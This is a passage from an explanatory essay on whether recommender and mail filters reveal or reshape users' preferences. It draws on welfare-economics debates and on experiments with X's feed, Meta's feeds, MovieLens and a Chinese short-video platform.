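Since he chooses each option at least once, the rule ranks neither above the other. To resolve such conflicts, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices in which a person misunderstood what was on offer because of a failure of attention, memory, forecasting or learning. For example, American visitors to Britain look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This behavior is not evidence that they want to be run over. In this framework, a choice is a mistake if it was made under such a failure and conflicts with choices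 made without one.

The brother's choice in the middle row may qualify if the subject line led him to expect a different story. His choice in the top row is harder to dismiss because he knew what he was opening, so his morning choices still conflict with his judgment on Sunday.

The judgment he makes on Sunday, when he is calm, is not clearly the right one to use. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar conflict, in which someone chooses one thing in advance and another in the moment. Some would trust the advance choice because it is made away from temptation. Others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is close. Asking the person which choice to respect doesn't settle the matter, because he would have to answer in advance too, when he is as far from the reward as he was when he made the advance choice.

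So somebody has to decide what counts as an error. Bernheim and Rangel want evidence from psychology and neuroscience, or from simpler signs, such as a person's own statement that he overlooked something. Where experts disagree, they suggest checking whether the conclusion changes when the disputed choices are put back into the analysis. In the brother's case, his mail provider would probably decide. If it earned more when he read more, it would have a motive to find few errors in his morning choices.

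### Correcting him may not reveal a preference

Even a provider that honestly tries to identify a user's reflective preferences might be looking for something that doesn't exist. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize the practice of correcting people's choices to recover their underlying preferences. They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

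Their argument uses a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits of attention, information, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts may not determine which is better for him, all things considered. If they don't, he would feel Joe's inclination towards whatever is in front and could act on it without breaking any rule of sound reasoning. Removing Joe's errors would then not uncover a fixed preference for either.

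The brother, for example, might read whichever of the newsletter and the news summary was at the top, even with every relevant fact in mind. The preferred order that a filter was trying to infer would then depend on the order he was shown.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. Customers facing complicated energy tariffs often pay more than they need to for the same supply. The equivalent in the brother's inbox would be opening the same newsletter twice because it went to both of his addresses. But most disputes about what a filter should show him can't be settled by an objective ranking like price.

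Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that correcting preferences doesn't require an inner agent or a hidden reasoning process. It can rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. If the brother wants his mornings free for the guitar, believes that the newsletters use them up, and wants the newsletters anyway, his attitudes clash. The reply addresses the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't settle what the filter should do, because the brother could remove the clash by giving up either the newsletters or the guitar.

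The objection applies less to Bernheim and Rangel's method, which leaves two options unranked when a person's sound choices conflict. As a result, the emails people are most torn over get no label. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's later criticisms and argues that Sugden's alternative, which judges arrangements by the opportunities they give people, also has limits.

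### Wants that follow the supply

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster, in his chapter of Sen and Williams's collection, calls this adaptive preference formation, where people adjust what they want to what they can get without meaning to or noticing. He objects to judging an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants if the arrangement produced those wants.

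Suppose the filter has hidden film criticism from the brother for two years, and he has come to think critics are pretentious. More information might not help, because he may already know every fact about film criticism that anyone could tell him.

Elster separates adaptation from learning by whether the change in preference reverses. A developer could restore the film reviews for a few months and then remove them again. If the brother came to like them and still missed them afterwards, he probably learned something about what he enjoys. If he liked them only while they were there, his preference was adapting to what was available. Elster warns that the test isn't perfect, because addiction can also be irreversible.

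He tentatively adds a formal condition. Let P₁ be a person's strict preferences when one set of options is available, and P₂ the same person's strict preferences when another set is available. For the preferences to be autonomous, there should be no options *x* and *y* such that

x P₁ y and y P₂ x

Suppose the brother prefers reviews to gossip while he can get both. He passes if he becomes indifferent once the reviews are gone, since he may have stopped bothering with a distinction he can't use, but he fails if he comes to prefer gossip.

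The condition catches one kind of distortion, and Elster admits he has no general test for autonomous wants. But he suggests that a want can't be an adaptation to necessity if the person knows he is free to do otherwise. The brother can leave the newsletters unopened, so his taste for them doesn't count as such an adaptation. His lack of interest in reviews that never reach him is more suspect.

A wider choice could also make the brother less content, if he now wants to read reviews and see films he has no time for. Elster says the Industrial Revolution may have raised people's wants faster than their ability to satisfy them, but that this would not be enough to condemn it, because gaining autonomy can matter more than losing some satisfaction. By that reasoning, a filter that kept the brother happy by keeping his interests narrow would not necessarily be better.

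### Estimate, ask or leave it to him

The brother's log shows that he opened the newsletters, and a survey could show that he says he wants fewer. Neither records his reflective preference, because he has never reflected on what he wants. Harsanyi acknowledges that informed preferences are "theoretical constructs" that nobody can observe directly. A developer who wants to use them as the standard can estimate them, ask for them, or build the filter so that it doesn't need them.

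Infante and colleagues describe a method from medicine for choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The doctor fits those answers with a model that includes typical distortions, such as misjudging probabilities and giving losses extra weight. The doctor then removes the distortions from the fitted model to estimate what the patient would have chosen without them.

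A mail program could do something similar. Suppose the brother's interest in a newsletter's topic adds −1 to its score and a teasing subject line adds 2. The logistic function used in Priority Inbox converts the total of 1 into a 73% chance that he opens it. If the developer treats the teaser as a distortion and leaves it out, the score drops to −1, the chance drops to 27%, and the newsletter moves down. But the arithmetic would be the same for people who enjoy teasing subject lines.

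Asking him avoids that assumption but interrupts him. Suppose the program estimates a 60% chance that on reflection he would want the newsletters out of his inbox, and that showing an unwanted one and hiding a wanted one each carry a penalty of 1. Hiding them is the better guess, with an expected penalty of 0.4 each, or 12 for a month's 30 newsletters. A question that settled the matter would be worthwhile if it bothered him less than 12 unwanted newsletters would. If hiding a wanted newsletter is twice as bad as showing an unwanted one, the program should show them all, with an expected penalty of 18, so asking is even more valuable.

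This calculation assumes that he would stop and think before answering. The program could help by telling him that he opened all 30 newsletters last month and spent 20 hours on them. But the wording of the question could decide his answer. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Those who had been given the mug valued it at a median of $7.12, and those who had not valued it at $3.12. Similarly, he could choose to keep the newsletters if asked "Do you want to give up these newsletters?" but decline them if asked "Do you want to receive these newsletters?"

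Asking the user in advance would not keep his current mood out of the answer either. In another experiment, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same.

Reflection can also create a preference where none existed. The statistician Leonard Savage found that his choices between gambles broke a rule of his theory of rational choice. He redescribed the gambles as tickets in a lottery and decided that one of his choices had been wrong. Someone less attached to the theory might have kept both choices and given up the rule. If the brother answers "fewer" after studying his 20 hours, the program can follow that considered answer, but he may not have had that preference before he studied them.

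The program could instead leave the decision to the brother, for example by collecting the newsletters in a clearly labelled folder with a switch that returns them to the inbox. This fits Sugden's emphasis on opportunity and requires no theory of the brother's errors. But he has to use the switch, and until he does, the newsletters stay where the developer's default puts them. Many of the phone users studied by Allcott and colleagues did set limits on their apps, but a survey had guided them through it.

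### The charge of paternalism

If a filter hides mail that the brother would open, because a better-informed version of him would disapprove, the filter is paternalistic. He could reasonably resent this, since he is an adult, the newsletters are legal, and the better-informed version of him is a model built by a company.

Infante and colleagues report an argument by Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler about a cafeteria director who has to put some food at the front of the counter, where customers choose more of whatever is there. The director can't just give customers what they would choose on their own, because what they choose depends on the display. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that the director should arrange the food to make customers better off. They call this approach libertarian paternalism, which Sunstein describes as steering people in certain directions while preserving their freedom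 of choice.

An inbox has to be in some order too. If the program puts the newsletters at the top because the brother opens whatever is at the top, its ordering determines what he opens, and his impulse to open it is then treated as the reason for the ordering. Ranking by impulse is therefore not a neutral policy from which paternalists depart.

But the cafeteria argument shows only that some influence is unavoidable, and some kinds may still be worse than others. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Infante and colleagues also discuss, contrast rational persuasion with "shaping", which uses flaws in people's decision-making to get them to choose one option. Telling the brother about his 20 hours is persuasion. Hiding the newsletters where he won't think to look, or putting the most teasing subject line first, is shaping. Listing mail by date also affects what he reads, but it doesn't exploit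 anything the program has learned about his weaknesses.

Sunstein and Thaler say they aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden argues that they switch between two interpretations of this phrase, and that their case would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either. Who counts as the judge matters a great deal for the filter. It could be the user who says "fewer" today, or the developer's estimate of what that user would say if his preferences were corrected. The actual user may be badly informed, but only he can complain when the filter gets his preferences wrong.

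*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the assumption behind this search, that human preferences are the basic standard for AI. It argues that AI systems should follow norms suited to their role, which the people affected would have to agree on. For a mail assistant, the norms might resemble those of a good secretary, who passes on anything with a deadline, follows standing instructions and doesn't secretly throw things away. The brother has said that he wants fewer newsletters, so a secretary would hold some back, tell him where they were, and return them to the pile if he asked, without needing to know what he would want with perfect information.

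## Experiments on whether recommendations change what people want

In the invented case of the brother's inbox, two years without film reviews left him thinking critics are pretentious. Researchers can test for the same effect in real people by changing what a filter shows them and then asking for their opinions or ratings. They have to assign the versions at random, because people who choose an algorithmic feed may have wanted different things from the start.

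Random assignment can show that a filter caused a change, but not what kind of change. The translator might start following a campaigner because a feed altered her politics, or only because she learned from the feed that he exists.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, people on X could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run two experiments at once.

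The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who said they used X at least several times a month. About 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers, who worked independently of X, assigned each person to one of the feeds at random and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Altogether, 4,965 people completed a survey at both ends:

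| Feed before the study | Assigned to the algorithmic feed | Assigned to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 580 (switched on) | 626 (no change) |
| Algorithmic | 1,918 (no change) | 1,841 (switched off) |

Everyone in the top row had been using the chronological feed, so the difference between its two groups is the effect of switching the algorithm on. The difference in the bottom row is the effect of switching it off. Comparing the groups within a column would mix the effect of the feed with whatever had led people to choose it.

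The results below are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for switching on:

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
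| All these political opinions combined | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 (0.03 to 0.31) | +0.01 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 (0.05 to 0.32) | −0.01 |

None of the effects of switching off was statistically significant. The closest was the drop in engagement, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.01.

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, it moves someone from the middle of the group to above about 55% of the group. Among people who switched the algorithm on, 25.2% called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The interval for that difference runs from 0.8 to 10.2 percentage points, so the true effect could be tiny or fairly large.

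Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other (affective polarization). The changes in opinion seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, but Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample was too small to compare such groups reliably.

### Why switching off did not undo the effect

If the algorithm's influence lasted only while people used it, switching it off should have moved opinions by about −0.12. The estimated change was +0.02, and its P value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A small sample can't explain the lack of an effect, because this half of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other half.

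Gauthier and colleagues looked for an explanation in the posts people saw and the accounts they followed. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. News organizations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the algorithmic ones. The algorithmic feeds had a larger share of posts from political activists (27.3% compared with 21.5%) and of conservative posts (17.1% compared with 14.6%).

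The researchers also collected lists of the accounts followed by 2,387 participants who had shared their usernames. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and those follows also affect the chronological feed. Suppose the translator has always used "Following" and moves to "For You" for the summer, where she sees and follows a conservative activist she had never heard of. When she goes back to "Following" in September, she still sees his posts, even though no algorithm is choosing them.

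The data fit this explanation. After people had used the algorithm for seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched it on (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5). There was no such difference before the experiment. People who switched the algorithm off kept following nearly the same mix of accounts.

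However, nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again. The evidence that people keep following accounts after the algorithm is switched off comes from a separate group, who were already using it before the study began. They may have kept following the accounts because they valued them, or because they never got round to unfollowing them. Their opinions may also have lasted regardless of which accounts they followed, since people don't usually drop an opinion when they stop seeing the posts that led them to it.

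The two groups may also have differed in ways that affected the result. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a degree and used X more for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found the asymmetry. But they acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may, for example, want more control and so react differently to the same posts.

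### The follow as a label

A follow looks like one of the better labels available to X. The user gives it on purpose, it usually takes more thought than pausing over a post, and she can withdraw it at any time. X also uses it to favour posts from accounts she follows.

In this experiment, though, the system helped to produce the label. The translator chose to follow the campaigner, but she probably would not have done so if the algorithm had shown her someone else. An engineer who compared the campaigner's posts in her July feed with her list of follows in September would still conclude that the algorithm had judged her taste correctly.

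She could have followed him for one of several reasons. She may always have wanted posts like his and not known where to find them, in which case the algorithm helped her find them without shifting her preferences. She may have changed her mind about immigration and gone looking for people who agreed with her, so her interest in his posts followed from a change in belief. Or she may have avoided political arguments in June and come to enjoy them by September, which is clearly a preference shift.

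The experiment measured opinions and follows, which don't distinguish these cases. The question about policy priorities comes closest to measuring a want, because it asks what people would like the government to work on. But someone can move crime up the list after reading that it is rising, without wanting to be safe any more than before. A more direct test would show people the same posts before and after the seven weeks and ask each time which ones they wanted to see, as Milli and colleagues did on a single occasion.

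The study may also have been too short to detect changes in political identity. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), identity may shift more slowly than opinions on current issues and could need much longer than several weeks. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist who commented on the experiment in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), points out that nobody knows whether the effect would grow or fade over a longer period. The study also covers only people who already used X often, so it can't show how the algorithm affects new users.

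### Why Facebook and Instagram showed no effect

In an earlier experiment, during the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move a random sample of consenting users from the default feeds on Facebook and Instagram to chronological ones. Their paper, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, seemed to show that feed algorithms don't influence political attitudes.

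Guess and colleagues report that the change had large effects on what people did and saw. People spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and they saw less uncivil content on Facebook. But the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

This experiment corresponds to the bottom row of the X study, where people who had been using an algorithm stopped. Those users didn't change their political opinions either. Guess and colleagues' results conflict with the X study only if switching an algorithm off necessarily reverses the effects of switching it on, which the X study gives good reason to doubt. Their participants could have kept the friends, pages and opinions they had acquired under the algorithm.

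The same objection applies to two other experiments from the collaboration with Meta. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* notes that reducing posts from like-minded sources didn't change political attitudes, and neither did reducing reshared posts. Both experiments took posts away from people who were already using the platform.

Removing the whole platform may have a larger effect, because it also removes the accounts people follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

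These results don't show that switching on Facebook's algorithm would have changed anyone's opinions. X in 2023 had a different owner, more political conversation and an algorithm that favoured conservative posts. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, who also spoke to Science Media Centre Spain, calls the two findings complementary and thinks that algorithms designed to increase engagement could favour other political views in other countries. Neither study found any effect on affective polarization, one of the outcomes that both measured most directly.

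However, in a separate study on X that Gauthier and colleagues mention, a browser extension did influence how people felt about the other party by moving posts expressing hostility to political opponents up or down in their feeds.

### A number beside the rating scale

A feed changes many things at once. In smaller experiments, researchers have kept the item the same and changed only the system's predicted rating for it.

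Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to re-rate films. People were highly consistent when they saw no prediction. When they saw a "predicted" rating one point above or below their original one, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction. The participants had already seen the films, so the predicted rating may only have filled gaps in their memory.

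Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, avoided this problem by having people rate something they had just watched. In the first of three experiments, 206 people saw the same episode of a little-known comedy. Most of them also saw a prediction of how many stars out of five they would give it. The researchers had made the predictions up, and displayed them to some people before the episode and to others after it. The average ratings were:

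| Displayed prediction | Before the episode | After the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 stars | 3.48 | 3.43 |
| 1.5 stars | 2.78 | 2.88 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode an average of 3.22.

The right-hand column is more informative because a prediction shown after the episode can't have made the jokes funnier, yet it moved the ratings almost as much as one shown beforehand. The researchers conclude that the prediction probably acts while people are deciding on their rating. If so, it distorts the label without changing how much they enjoyed the episode, although it might also affect how they later remember it.

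People copied the number less when the researchers described the system as in early development. The gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 stars to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant.

The second experiment used a real recommender system, which chose an unfamiliar programme for each of 197 people. Some saw the system's true prediction, some saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and some saw no prediction. Ratings were 0.40 stars above the true prediction in the raised group and 0.12 below it in the lowered group. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers altered the predictions by various amounts. On average, each star added to or taken from the prediction moved the rating by 0.35 stars.

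A pull of this kind should make a system look more accurate than it is. If the translator would give a film 3 stars and the system predicts 4, a pull of 0.35 raises her rating to 3.35 and cuts the measured error from 1 to 0.65. The experiments suggest a smaller gain when people see the system's true predictions. For jokes, the differences between predictions and ratings had a standard deviation of 0.97 when people saw the true prediction and 1.07 when they saw none. For television, the standard deviation was 0.96 with the prediction and 0.94 without it. Much of the difference between predictions and ratings may arise because people rate things inconsistently, which showing them a prediction doesn't remove.

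Some of the same researchers later looked for ways to reduce this bias. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, they found that showing the prediction as a graphic instead of a number made the bias smaller, but no design they tried removed it. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* reports that correcting the ratings afterwards with an algorithm is "very problematic", probably because the effect varies so much between users and items. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the altered predictions and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across individuals, so a standard correction would overcorrect some people's ratings and undercorrect others'. It is safer to collect the rating before the user sees the prediction.

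### Recommended films and what people expected of them

A recommendation can lead someone to watch a film without changing their taste at all. It may bring the film to their attention, or it may persuade them that they would like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tried to separate these effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't show them. The experiment ran for about six months in 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users. It worked like this:

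1. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and grouped them in threes, so that the films in each group had similar predictions.
2. They picked one film from each group at random as a possible recommendation. Another could appear only in surveys, and the third was a control that appeared in neither.
3. When a user visited the site, a survey asked about ten films. For each one the user hadn't seen, it asked what rating they expected to give it and how certain they were.
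4. The home page then recommended eight films and displayed their predicted ratings.

The survey brought a film to the user's attention without recommending it, so comparing the surveyed films with the controls isolates the effect of attention. MovieLens can't observe what people watch, so the researchers used two measures. The looser one counted a film as watched when the user rated it. The stricter one also required evidence that the viewing was recent, such as an earlier survey in which the user had marked the film as unseen. In the groups that contained a film the site had surveyed or recommended, users watched these shares:

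| | Control | Survey only | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser measure | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Stricter measure | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% |

By the stricter measure, attention alone had little effect on viewing, and a recommendation more than doubled viewing compared with a mention in the survey. Attention had a larger effect by the looser measure, but the survey may just have prompted people to rate films they had seen long before.

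Aridor and colleagues attribute much of the remaining effect to information. People were more likely to watch films they expected to like and films they felt sure about, so a recommendation could work by changing those expectations. But on average, recommendations didn't change how certain people were or how close their expected ratings were to the site's prediction. Effects appeared only when people had been very uncertain. For the most uncertain users, the estimates imply that a recommendation lowered uncertainty by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 and moved the expected rating about 0.06 stars closer to the prediction.

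Those changes look too small to explain the extra viewing. In the study's data, viewing was about 1 percentage point higher when the expected rating was one star higher, and about 3 points higher with complete certainty than with complete uncertainty. Even for the most uncertain users, the two changes together would therefore add only about 0.1 points, while recommendations added between 1.2 and 1.8.

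Part of the gap may come from the experiment's design. The second survey could measure expectations only for films that people still hadn't watched, so it missed anyone whom the recommendation had quickly persuaded to watch. Recommendations also led people to look for more information, raising the share of films whose details page a user visited by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%. Mentioning a film in the survey had no such effect. People who read the page changed their expectations more.

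*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, again concludes that information matters more than attention, particularly for less experienced consumers. The team's model assumes that how much a person would like a given film is fixed, and that a recommendation only helps the person predict it. If a summer of recommended westerns had given someone a taste for westerns, the team would have interpreted the change as learning.

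Other researchers can now look for such changes. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) makes public the expectations collected on the site, the ratings, and a full log of the recommendations each user saw. It also records when people declined to answer, which helps show whose expectations are missing.

The expectations have one advantage over MovieLens's ordinary ratings, which researchers have used as labels in thousands of papers. The survey hid the predicted rating, but the home page displays one beside every film. If seeing that prediction influences how users later rate the film, as seems to have happened in the television experiment, then some of the labels used to test new recommender systems partly reflect an old system's predictions.

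### What mail studies have measured

Research on mail filters, including Google's on Priority Inbox, has measured behaviour and time use. Yih and colleagues did describe people's wants changing as they tire of a newsletter, but didn't suggest that the filter caused the change.

An experiment like the one on X could be run with mail. A provider could switch a priority filter on for a random half of the people who had never used one, and off for a random half of those who had. Before and after the change, it could ask everyone to sort the same twenty sample messages by how much they would want to see each one. The samples would have to appear in random order and without importance markers, because a marker could sway people's answers, as a predicted rating beside a film can.

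## Systems that learn from behaviour they have influenced

The experiment on X changed people's feeds once and measured the effect after seven weeks. A deployed filter keeps learning for years, and each round of training uses behaviour that earlier rounds influenced.

In this feedback loop, the filter's model of a person can drift, or what the person wants can change. The log may look the same in either case, as with the translator's shoe sale.

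Suppose the translator's mail program features ten newsletters a week, some quiet and some alarming, and divides the ten places in proportion to what she opened the week before. She has no preference and opens about half of either kind. In a week with five of each, she happens to open three alarming newsletters and two quiet ones, so the program features six alarming and four quiet ones the next week. She again opens half of each, three alarming and two quiet, and the program keeps the new split. Because of one week's chance result, it continues to favour alarming newsletters as if she preferred them. Her neighbour's program has settled on the same split, but he really has come to prefer alarming newsletters.

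The program could avoid this particular mistake by measuring the share of featured newsletters of each kind that she opened, which is 50% for both. In a real inbox, though, that share also depends on where the newsletters appear and how well the program picks them. If the program learns which alarming newsletters are best written, she may open more of them without liking alarm any more than before.

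Randomized exposure avoids this problem. The program could pick the newsletters and their order at random on a few randomly chosen days, then repeat this some months later. If the translator's opening rates are the same in both periods, only the program's model of her has drifted. If the neighbour opens more alarming newsletters than before, something about him or the news has changed. A comparison group with unfiltered mail would help to tell which, because a banking crisis would make everyone open more alarming newsletters.

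Ratings of sample messages, collected outside the system as in the mail experiment suggested earlier, would serve the same purpose. Neither method shows why the neighbour changed. He may now enjoy alarm more, or he may have learned that the alarming newsletters are more accurate.

### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce late-night viewing by asking 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, used the campaign to study how a recommender system reacts to new data.

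The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. When one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system raised the ranking scores of the reminder clips, making them more likely to reach the feed. The bonus ended for that user after one clip appeared. The campaign lasted about a week. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from the campaign group and 100,000 from the control group. About 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

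The campaign group stayed up later:

| Difference from the control group | Campaign week | Following eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +6.9% at first, falling to +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.18% | +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no clear effect |
| Live-stream viewing | No clear effect | No clear effect |

These averages cover everyone in the campaign group, including those who never received a clip. If the clips caused the whole difference, they raised night use that week by about 93% among people who received one because of the campaign. That is a very large effect for one clip in a feed of roughly 400 videos a day. Among people who had not used the app at night in the previous week, night use fell very slightly, as intended, but the drop was barely distinguishable from chance.

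Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity entertainment. Because it rarely showed them any, they had few chances to correct the estimate. The same one-sided feedback keeps a wanted sender in an unread spam folder. The campaign showed these users celebrities, and their responses corrected the estimate. Their feeds then suited them better, so they watched more.

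The researchers express this idea in a model. The system has a belief, *m*, about how much celebrity content a group of users wants, and uses it to set the share of such content in the feed. When new evidence, *s*, arrives, the system gives it a weight, *ω*:

new belief = (1 − ω)m + ωs

Changing the feed carries a penalty, so the system does it only if its belief moves far enough. Say the belief is 0.5, the users' true preference is 0.9, and the belief has to move by more than 0.1. Ordinary weeks produce little evidence about celebrities, so *ω* might be 0.1. The belief then moves to 0.54, so the system leaves the feed alone. If the campaign raises *ω* to 0.5, the belief moves to 0.7, and the system updates the feed. The match between feed and user, which the model defines as 1 minus the squared gap between them, improves from 0.84 to 0.96.

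### Did the system learn, or did the viewers change?

Luo and colleagues infer this explanation from what happened to the feeds. They split viewing into two parts:

videos watched = videos served × share of served videos watched

A change in what the system serves suggests that the system has learned something, while a change in the share of it that people watch may mean that the people have changed. Better choices by the system would also raise that share.

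Both parts changed, and the changes lasted after the campaign. In relative terms, games' share of the feed was 3.9% higher than in the control group, and anime's was 2.5% higher. Gains were larger in categories that celebrity fans had already tended to see. People also watched a larger share of what they were served in almost every category, but this increase was not clearly linked to celebrity content. The researchers conclude that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. They would have expected a larger increase in celebrity-related categories if the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities.

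The small change in celebrity entertainment fits this account poorly. In the eight weeks after the campaign, its share of the feed rose from 2.03% to about 2.04%, a relative increase of only 0.6%. Games gained far more, even though the mistaken picture was supposed to be about celebrities. The researchers also expected the biggest correction among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

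Habit is another possible explanation. Allcott and colleagues found signs of it in phone use, and a few late nights in the campaign week could have led to more. If people watch more games and anime at night, staying up would also change the mix of videos. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed across 38 categories. They also point to live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not affect and which people watched no more than before. The live-stream result is good evidence against a general attachment to the platform, but weaker evidence against a new habit of watching short videos in bed.

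A second random assignment could have separated the explanations. After the campaign, the platform could have retrained the system without that week's data for a random half of the campaign group. If their night use had then fallen to the control group's level, that would have indicated that the system's learning was keeping people up, and if it had stayed high, that the people themselves had changed.

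Even if Luo and colleagues are right, the correction only shows what people will watch at 3 a.m. The platform ran the campaign because it thought many of them would be better off asleep, and the researchers leave open the effect on users' welfare.

### Two years of simulated shopping

Platforms seldom let outsiders run experiments for years, so many researchers simulate the feedback loop instead. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, began with the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 people. They then simulated 24 months of shopping by these people and retrained the recommender system every month on the simulated purchases.

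For each purchase, a simulated shopper has a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, of picking from the system's list of 20 recommended items. Otherwise, the shopper picks from a set of generally popular items (40%), items the shopper has often bought before (40%) and random unfamiliar items (20%).

The researchers measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread equally over items and approaches 1 when a few items dominate. When they raised the adoption rate from 0 to 100%, the average shopper's purchases became more evenly spread, and their Gini coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender system. For most systems, however, the purchases of the whole group became more concentrated on popular items. The overlap between different people's purchases rose by as much as 110% with a system called LightGCN and fell by up to 33% with another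 called NeuMF.

Their follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), added music listening data from Last.fm and tracked the results month by month. People who relied more on recommendations still tended to have more evenly spread consumption. But at any given adoption rate, individual consumption became less even over time with every system tested. The researchers conclude that the gain in individual variety is an illusion and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

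The simulation only partly supports blaming the recommender system for this. Barlacchi and colleagues report a similar downward trend in variety at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, where nobody takes any recommendations. Much of the narrowing must therefore come from how the simulated people choose for themselves, which includes going back to old favourites.

The measure is also a little misleading, because a person's Gini coefficient counts only the items they have bought. Someone who buys only coffee and vitamins, five times each, gets 0, the score for perfect variety. Someone who buys coffee ten times and ten other things once each gets 0.41.

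These simulated people have no wants apart from their rule for choosing, and each month's purchases change the inputs to that rule. This is the larger obstacle to telling a mistaken picture of someone's preferences from a change in those preferences. The simulations can show that choices narrow under certain assumptions, but not whether the people have come to want less variety.

### Tastes that follow predictions

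Researchers at Facebook and Harvard built changing tastes into their model from the start. In Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, each round has three steps:

1. The system predicts how likely a person is to like each item, and shows items with high predictions more often.
2. The person's real reaction is slightly more extreme than the prediction. Items the system expects the person to like are a bit more welcome than predicted, and the others a bit less.
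3. The system adjusts its predictions to match the reactions.

Suppose the system predicts a 62% probability that the neighbour will like an alarming newsletter. With the weakest drift the researchers simulated, the real probability is 69%. If the system then raises its prediction to 69%, the real probability rises to 75%, and after another round to 79%. For a newsletter that starts below 50%, the probability falls in the same way. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this process never stabilises. In their simulations, even content that made up 0.1% of the catalogue became more and more likely to reach users who had some initial interest in it.

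In this model, the system's predictions about the neighbour are never far off. An engineer would see fairly accurate predictions and an increasingly enthusiastic reader, and would see the same things if the personalization were successful.

However, the drift is an assumption, and real people may resist it more than these simulated people do. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, addresses two findings that seem to conflict. Automated accounts that accept every recommendation end up with increasingly partisan or false content, yet records of real users suggest that recommendations are not the main way people reach extreme content. In the paper's simulations, most users get little from such content and skip it, which can lead the system to recommend it less. The same kind of loop can therefore reduce exposure as well as increase it.

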